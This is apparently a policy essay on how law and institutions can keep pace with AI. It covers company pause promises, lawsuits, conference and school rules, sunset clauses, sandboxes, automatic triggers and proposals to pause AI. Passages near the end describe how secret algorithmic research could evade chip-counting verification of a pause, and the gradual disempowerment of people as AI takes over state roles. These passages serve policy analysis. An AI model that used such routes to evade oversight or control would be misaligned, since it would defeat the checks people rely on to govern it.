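On 26 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models, and two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). The pause is evidence that a company can stop alone despite competition. But it came more than two months after the July announcement, and OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume. By 17 November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked it second among all models.

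The legal response has relied on older law. Within days, two members of Congress introduced a bill to require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Congress had apparently not passed it by early December. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

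Bonta also calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins on that point, a voluntary promise will have gained legal force, much as Marchant expected. A win could also lead companies to promise less, because a company can't deceive anyone with a promise it never made. The nuisance claim avoids that problem because it concerns OpenAI's actions.

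### The antitrust problem

In July, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimated that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10 per cent, because its staff and computing power would go to competitors. It therefore urged each company to say publicly that it would slow down if its competitors did, even at the risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

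By 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported the call for a slowdown. That day, chatbot subscribers sued the three companies and Anthropic, alleging that their leaders' public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

Antitrust law generally allows a company to limit its own output, but an agreement among competitors to limit theirs is suspect. A promise that depends on what rivals do looks much more like an agreement than a promise to stop alone does, so the kind of promise most likely to work also carries the most legal risk. The subscribers will still have to show that the executives agreed on something, not just that they said similar things in public.

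Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Such guidance, which would also be soft law, could reassure companies about what the government will prosecute, but it would not stop customers from suing.

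The call has not visibly slowed anyone down. November's record score on Epoch's index was above the earlier trend, although developers had probably started work on those models before September.

### Conferences, hiring committees and schools

Academics have less money at stake, and some have changed their rules quickly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, which the conference lists publicly under the author's name, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining the work.

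The committee allows both authors and reviewers to use AI. A ban would have been hard to enforce because reviewers often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a proof. They can watch someone explain it, though, and the five-paper limit is even easier to check. These rules are soft law because no court enforces them, but the committee can reject a paper that breaks them.

The rules have not reduced the workload. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as each of the two previous editions received, though there might have been more without the limit.

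A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar limit for hiring, which complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026). Committees would consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The norm is only a proposal so far, and nobody can punish a department that ignores it.

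A limit on the number of papers considered in hiring may not need much enforcement. A department that ignores long lists of AI-written papers may well hire better people, whereas a company that keeps a promise to pause AI development loses ground to its rivals. Candidates would also have less reason to produce such lists if enough departments stopped counting them. The limit is likely to fail mainly where deans or funding agencies still reward large numbers of papers.

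Schools are different because a public school district can issue formal rules. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that the two largest American districts announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

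New York had already tried a ban, blocking ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release. It lifted the block in May and encouraged teachers to explore the technology. The first ban came faster than almost any other public response to AI but lasted less than five months. The new bans are too recent to judge. They will also be much easier to enforce in a classroom than at home, where whether pupils write their own homework will depend on their norms and their parents'.

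### Has public opinion changed anything?

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* that 73 per cent of respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

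The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are somewhat concerned with people who are very concerned. The poll question was also about something AI could do, which people may worry about without thinking it likely. Neither result shows how much anyone would give up for slower progress.

People keep using AI despite their worries, and the share of American firms that use it is still rising. Worrying about AI and using it may be consistent, since one person who gives up a chatbot loses its help without slowing the industry. Opinion seems to have more effect where people can act together locally, as opponents of data centres have done.

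The effect of public opinion on the law is hard to separate from other causes. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT before California brought its case. Most state attorneys general are elected, so they have reason to pay attention to voters' fears, but they also had specific injuries to sue over. At the federal level, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, even though majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast.

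### A bridge to law or a substitute for it?

Supporters of soft law see it as a bridge that provides some protection while legislators learn what works. Skeptics see a substitute that companies offer to avoid regulation and abandon when it becomes expensive. The record contains some of each:

| Response | Kind of rule | Who can enforce it | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause | Soft law | Anthropic alone | Dropped |
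| Published risk frameworks | Soft law, then statute | Public authorities | Now compulsory in some places |
| Access for evaluators | Soft law | The companies | Narrower at OpenAI than promised |
| Public admission of incidents | Norm | Journalists and other critics | Uneven |
| STOC submission rules | Soft law | Programme committee | First year |
| Three-paper limit in hiring | Proposed norm | Nobody | Untested |
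| School bans | Formal rules | School districts | First New York ban reversed; new ones untested |

The published frameworks are the best evidence that voluntary rules can lead to law. Legislators had working examples to copy, and companies already had staff who knew how to write them. Outside evaluators may also help lead to law. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic have led to calls to regulate self-improving AI.

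But the part that became law placed little burden on companies, because publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work. The promise that could have lost Anthropic its position became less binding, and some of the company's old commitments are now only recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation.

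Opponents of regulation have long argued that rules can't keep up with technology. Torreggiani and colleagues cite the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who found that industrialists in the steam age claimed rapid innovation made rules obsolete, while boilers kept exploding into the early 1900s. Massachusetts passed boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. In 1915, American mechanical engineers published a voluntary national code, which many states made compulsory.

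## How could institutions be made faster, and what would it cost?

The boiler code became law one state at a time, as each legislature took it up. Some proposals would save legislators part of that work by building future changes into a rule from the start. Others would help officials notice sooner that a rule is out of date. Each would shorten only some stages of the delay.

### Laws that expire

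A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause can shorten the decision stage, because opponents risk less by letting a temporary law pass. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that statutes with such clauses are more likely to pass. However, legislators may add the clauses mainly to bills that were already close to passing.

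The expiry date also makes somebody look at an old rule, so problems are recognised sooner. Texas reviews its agencies this way. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), the reviews have saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on them. That is about $27 million a year in a state that spends more than $100 billion annually, and the savings do not show that Texan rules kept up with change.

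The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a broader study of American states from 1963 to 2022. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that clauses ending whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, though these varied considerably between states. Clauses ending regulations helped only where legislators seriously reviewed the regulations and a rule lapsed if nobody acted; otherwise the expiry dates became symbolic.

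Sunset clauses do not always keep security powers temporary. Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* quotes the law professor Emily Berman, who concluded that sunset clauses helped to entrench such powers. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) suggest that legislators take a bill on trust because they expect to review it later, and that the review is then perfunctory. The legal scholar Gersen, who also studied the laws that followed September 2001, views temporary legislation more favourably and would make it the normal choice in certain well-defined fields.

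Faster technological change makes cursory reviews more likely. A legislature with 100 AI rules that each last five years has to review 20 a year. If it cuts the period to one year to keep up, it has to review all 100 every year with the same members and committees.

A scheduled review is milder, because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. This review did not produce the ban on nudification apps, which the Commission left out of its 2025 proposal.

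### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, usually before selling it. Officials can see problems early, and the company can learn to comply before its duties begin. A sandbox could therefore shorten both the recognition stage and the last stage, when a law takes effect.

Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* that firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering than firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent. This is good evidence that sandboxes help companies, but it does not show whether the sandbox helped the regulator write better rules or write them sooner.

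Spain's AI sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and by December the Spanish authority had published guidelines based on that experience for complying with the AI Act, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). Companies therefore had practical advice two years before the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

The rest of the EU has been much slower. The Commission proposed AI sandboxes in April 2021, but only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to move the deadline to August 2027 (*Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). Sandboxes are meant to help regulators keep up with technology, but they will have taken more than six years to reach every member state. Marcelin adds that companies may choose the country with the most lenient sandbox.

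A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act during the trial, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. Critics fear that this liability will discourage companies from taking part. But without it, patients or job applicants could go uncompensated for harm from a trial that mainly benefits the company.

### A trigger, from signal to action

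A trigger is a duty that starts automatically when a measurement passes a level set in advance. It mainly shortens the time between noticing a problem and acting on it, because legislators have already decided what should happen.

Liu suggests criteria for starting a review of warehouse automation. A review would begin if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. It would also begin if one platform controlled more than half of a regional market's automated capacity. The review could lead to advance notice to workers, retraining partly paid for by the company and a faster competition review. An adjustment fund, possibly financed by employers, would support the people affected.

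Take the warehouse whose robots arrived in January 2027 and whose workers waited until January 2030 for wage support. With Liu's trigger and quarterly reports, events might go like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | Working hours begin to fall |
| April–June 2028 | Robots run for 125,000 hours, up 25 per cent on a year earlier; workers spend 176,000 hours on the affected tasks, down 12 per cent |
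| July 2028 | The company files its quarterly report |
| September 2028 | An outside auditor confirms the figures |
| October 2028 | A review opens automatically |
| December 2028 | Officials order notice to workers and retraining |
| January 2029 | The fund makes its first payments |

Support arrives 12 months after hours begin to fall, rather than 24 months after. Most of the time saved comes from having the reporting rules and the fund in place beforehand, and setting those up would itself require a law.

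The company also has ways to avoid the trigger:

| What the company does | Why the trigger fails | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Raises robot hours by 19 per cent a year | They double in four years without ever rising 20 per cent in one | Add a limit on growth over several years |
| Installs faster software | Robots do more work in the same hours | Count completed tasks as well as hours |
| Relabels picking as "quality checks" | Hours on affected tasks seem to rise or fall as the company likes | Audit work logs |
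| Hires robots and workers through a contractor | The hours appear in someone else's report | Count everything on the site |

Liu expects gaming and recommends records that outsiders can audit, independent verification and regular revision of the thresholds. The trigger can also fire when it shouldn't, for example when a small firm goes from ten robots to thirteen and so increases its fleet by 30 per cent. Liu would therefore scale the duties to the size of the deployment. The percentages are only illustrations, and nobody has tested them.

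Unemployment insurance offers a precedent for automatic triggers. Since 1970, American states have had to pay extra weeks of benefits when the unemployment rate among insured workers is high and has risen enough compared with the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, the rate stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising, which would have ended the extra benefits while jobs were still scarce. In December 2010, Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead. Because of the trigger, legislators didn't have to create a new programme in each recession, but they still had to intervene when an unusual one exposed a flaw in the formula.

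### People who watch the technology

Someone has to choose the measurements and notice when they stop being useful. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes the Adaptive Public-Sector Frontier AI Governance Framework for ministries, courts and regulators. Each institution would have a standing function that tracks what the most advanced models can do and looks for new kinds of harm or dependence. Officials would sort every use of AI by type of risk, sensitivity and how easily they could reverse a mistake, and agree "if-then" rules in advance.

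Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise claims, and its staff find that a new version can decide claims without help. A rule agreed in advance might require an official to check every refusal until the office has tested the new version. Xavier also wants institutions to combine several safeguards, redesign the work around the model and review everything at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months.

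If the top score on Epoch AI's capability index keeps rising by 14 points a year, models would gain 3.5 points between quarterly reviews, compared with about 46 points in the time the AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force. The framework could therefore greatly shorten the time it takes to notice a change. But it has not been trialled, as Xavier acknowledges, and many governments lack the staff to run it. In June 2026, only nine of the EU's 27 members had fully designated the authorities that oversee the AI Act, according to Forkast.

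Businesses and other private groups could cover some of the gap. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe three roles for them:

- AI developers and users manage risks in their own operations. Even a small firm could name a responsible executive, list its uses of AI and let staff overrule the system in important cases.
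- Large customers, investors and insurers reward safer products, for example by writing safety requirements into contracts.
- Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies help people through the change with retraining and reliable information.

These steps need no new law, so they could shorten the time before anyone acts. Cibralic and colleagues drew on published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises, which are better at showing what seems feasible than what works. The history of boiler safety provides a longer record. An insurer in Hartford, Connecticut, began inspecting the boilers it covered in 1866, four decades before Massachusetts passed its rules, but the insurance was voluntary and boilers continued to explode.

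### AI inside government

Governments can also use AI to speed up their own work. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a US inventory, begun in 2023, that lists over 1,000 federal uses of AI, from forecasting crop yields to analysing public comments. Most produce data or help officials make decisions. At that time, the inventory listed no agents that handled varied, complex jobs on their own.

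Drafting is easy to speed up. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor told colleagues only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. But laws are rarely late because of drafting. Talks between Parliament and the Council would have taken most of the AI Act's 39 months however quickly the Commission had written its draft.

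Using AI to read consultation responses is more promising. In 2025 the Scottish Government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials working separately found nearly the same themes. This could shorten a consultation by weeks without giving the public less time to respond.

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the results. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a model that looked for fraudulent firms in tax records. The model found some, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so.

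The risk is greatest when software makes decisions about people. America's tax agency automatically opens audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for its software to process. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could reduce the disparity by taking context into account and handling rich people's complicated returns, but that depends on whether the agency chooses to use it to audit the rich.

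Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong on a larger scale. From 2015, software averaged people's annual earnings across the year and billed welfare recipients who seemed to have under-reported their income. Many had simply worked irregularly. The government conceded in 2019 that such debts were unlawful, and the next year it agreed to refund about A$720 million for 470,000 of them. A modern model would probably have spotted the irregular work, but when any single system replaces officials, one mistake can affect hundreds of thousands of people before a court hears the first case.

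### Slowing AI instead

If institutions cannot speed up enough, governments could slow the technology. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do this by pausing advanced AI development. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across almost all mental work, or anything beyond it. One reason it gives is that some social systems depend on certain activities staying difficult or expensive. Courts, for example, cope partly because preparing a lawsuit takes effort.

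How much time a pause buys depends on what happens when it ends. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a law takes 40 months:

| | Growth by the time the law arrives |
|---|---|
| No pause | 10 times |
| One-year pause, then normal progress | 5 times |
| One-year pause at the start, then double speed until AI is back on its old trend | 10 times |

The last case is plausible because chip factories would keep running during the pause and researchers would keep having ideas. Developers would be back on trend after two years, 16 months before the law arrived. Legislators would gain more from a pause late in the process, or from one that lasted until the law was ready. But they could use even the early pause to gather evidence on harms that take time to appear, such as the effects of AI companions on children.

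A pause in training new AI models would help labour ministries less than it would help security agencies, because firms could keep adopting existing models. Most firms have barely started to adopt them.

The most familiar objection is competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, points out that those who hold back alone fall behind those who don't. Vinge expected this, and Anthropic said roughly the same when it dropped its promise to pause. An agreement covering every leading developer would answer the objection if each could tell whether the others were keeping to it.

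The history of nuclear testing suggests how verification might shape such an agreement. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspections, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on American terms. A very large training run is comparatively easy to check because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, while a better algorithm needs neither and is easy to hide.

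Hidden research would gradually weaken a limit on computing power. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, a secret project that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years and about 1,100 in four. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. A pause that relies on counting chips is therefore much more credible for a year or two than for a decade, unless it also restricts research.

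A pause would have other drawbacks. Patients would wait longer for any treatments that better AI might find, and governments would need strong powers to inspect private data centres. Those powers might outlast the pause, as the Patriot Act's powers outlasted the emergency that produced them.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues use Acemoğlu and Robinson's "narrow corridor", in which state and society balance each other, to explain why it is risky both to give governments more power and to let them fall behind. A country stays in the corridor only if both sides keep developing, as when more effective courts check a more effective tax office. Otherwise the state becomes too powerful for society to control (a "despotic Leviathan") or too weak to govern (an "absent Leviathan").

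*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses large language models to rate countries on the power of the state and the power of society. It places Britain and the United States inside the corridor, China and Iran on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo low on both measures. The results agree with Acemoğlu and Robinson's own examples, but the models had probably learned about those examples in training. The models also made at least one timing error. They had the Congolese state peaking under Mobutu and then collapsing around 1960, although Mobutu seized power in 1965.

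AI could make the state too strong by making surveillance cheap. Police now mostly look at camera footage after a crime, but a model could monitor every camera all the time. AI could also strictly enforce rules that were written with some leniency in mind. Many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty, and officers usually let them. Tesla's driving software did the same, which led to a recall in 2022. Bullock and colleagues see a benefit in strict enforcement, because it exposes bad laws and creates pressure to change them. But software can start fining everyone overnight, while reforming the law might take years.

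AI could also weaken the state if companies and individuals adopt it faster than officials do. AI advisers could arrange a firm's finances in ways that auditors can't follow, and criminals could hide behind false identities. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that if government moves slowly, "bad actors can use AI to run circles around the government".

A country could have both problems at once if its police tracked every protester while its regulators did not know what an AI company was training. Adding state capacity is therefore safer in some parts of government than in others. More engineers at the AI Office would mainly help it scrutinize powerful companies, while face recognition at demonstrations would mainly subject people with little power to surveillance.

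Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-protecting technology, human oversight of automated decisions, and experiments at several levels of government. These recommendations are broad, but Estonia has partly put them into practice. Its agencies share data electronically, which makes services fast, and residents can check online which agencies have looked up their records. Hammond discusses Estonia as a model in an interview with Forethought. But Estonia has only about 1.4 million people and built its system over decades, so a larger country might struggle to copy it quickly.

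### Governments that no longer need people

Elections are the visible reason democratic governments serve their citizens, but governments also need people to pay taxes, fight in armies, staff offices and obey the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the worry that if AI could take over these roles, governments would have less reason to care what people want. Good oversight rules would not remove that worry.

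Carvalho used a similar argument to explain why governments pay for schools and hospitals. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends it to political rights and to the state's power to use force. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The security forces did not open fire, and within weeks the regime was collapsing. That outcome would have been less likely if the security forces had been machines that carried out every order.

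The paper compares the danger to that in rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people, and often give them little say. Norway, the usual counterexample, found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, but it already had strong democratic institutions and still taxes its citizens heavily. This suggests that a country could keep its government responsive if it secured the relevant rights before the government stopped depending on people's work.

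Voters could also still remove a government that ignored them. This is a strong reply as long as officials, soldiers and judges respect the result, so the government's dependence on people matters here too. Designers could program automated systems to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to decide what counts as unlawful, and a government planning to ignore an election would want to make that decision itself.

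The argument applies much more to some kinds of automation than to others. A tool that sorts consultation responses leaves the government as dependent on taxpayers and soldiers as before. Automating police forces, or moving most taxable income from workers to a few AI companies, would greatly weaken that dependence. A legislature worried about this could let civil servants use AI freely for paperwork but require human agreement for any use of force.

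### When private bodies take over

Faster organisations may also take over work from slow governments. Hammond explains this in the second part of the Foundation for American Innovation series with an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. Companies do some work in-house because finding, negotiating with and supervising outside contractors takes time and money. Hammond thinks governments exist partly for the same reason. In principle, people harmed by a factory's smoke could bargain with its owner, but a state tax on the smoke is cheaper. If AI agents made bargaining and monitoring nearly free, private arrangements could replace many public ones.

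His example is Uber. Cities licensed taxis because passengers on the street could not tell whether a driver was honest or a fare was fair. An app could find the nearest car, quote a price and keep a record of the driver's ratings. Passengers then had less need for the old system, and New York's taxis lost most of their trips within five years. In New York and elsewhere, taxis often survived because of legal privileges such as special access to airports.

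In the third part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond imagines the same happening across government if it barely adapts. By the early to mid-2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts and push disputes into private arbitration. The drug regulator falls behind on reviewing new drugs, so patients turn to grey markets. Later, families leave public schools for AI tutors, and private cities with their own security replace local government.

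Courts could fall behind even if AI makes them more productive. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a month and can decide 1,100. If AI doubles the number of new cases, the backlog grows by 900 a month and reaches 10,800 after a year, or almost ten months of work. If AI also helps the court decide 50 per cent more cases, the backlog still reaches 4,200 after a year, or about two and a half months of work.

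Uber's history supports only part of this forecast. New York's taxi commission also licensed Uber's drivers, so public regulation never disappeared. The private system dealt well with passengers' problems, such as finding a car, but not with congestion or low driver pay, which passengers had little reason to fix. The city responded to those problems in 2018, seven years after Uber arrived, by capping the number of ride-hailing vehicles and setting minimum pay for drivers.

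Private replacements would probably have the same weakness elsewhere. A private arbitrator might settle a contract dispute in an afternoon to both companies' satisfaction, but a neighbour who breathes smoke from one company's factory would have no place in that process because they have no contract. People who could not afford to live in a secure private city would depend on whatever public services remained. Hammond presents this future as a warning and wants governments to adopt AI, give up functions that no longer make sense and rebuild the rest.

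### Which delays are worth keeping

Much of the time it takes to make a law is spent waiting, which benefits no one. Suppose a law takes 40 months, with 18 spent on consultation, debate and negotiation, and 22 on waiting for drafts, translations and a place on the timetable. Halving only the waiting would cut the total to 29 months. If AI capability doubled every year, it would grow about fivefold in that time, compared with tenfold in 40 months. Halving the other 18 months as well would reduce the growth to about threefold.

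That second way of saving time has much greater drawbacks. Consultation reveals mistakes, and people are more willing to obey a rule they dislike if they had a chance to argue against it. In Porto Alegre the councillors at least voted on the ordinance, but they did not know where its wording came from, so they could not ask whether anyone had checked it carefully. A government that made hundreds of rules this way would save time but lose much of the reason for having a council.

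Delay also damages institutions' legitimacy. Nudification apps were used on women's photographs in 2019, but the EU ban came only in 2026, so those women had little reason to respect the procedure that produced it. If people conclude that public bodies will never help them, they will turn to private ones, as Hammond expects, or to politicians who promise to ignore procedure.

Triggers partly solve this problem because legislators can hold the debate before the emergency. But they must choose a threshold years in advance, for technology they have not seen, and bind a later legislature that may disagree with it. To address this, the new duties could begin as soon as the threshold is met and expire after six months unless members vote to keep them. That would protect people while the harm is still new and give the legislature the final say, though the Patriot Act shows how easily members can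 renew a temporary power without much thought.
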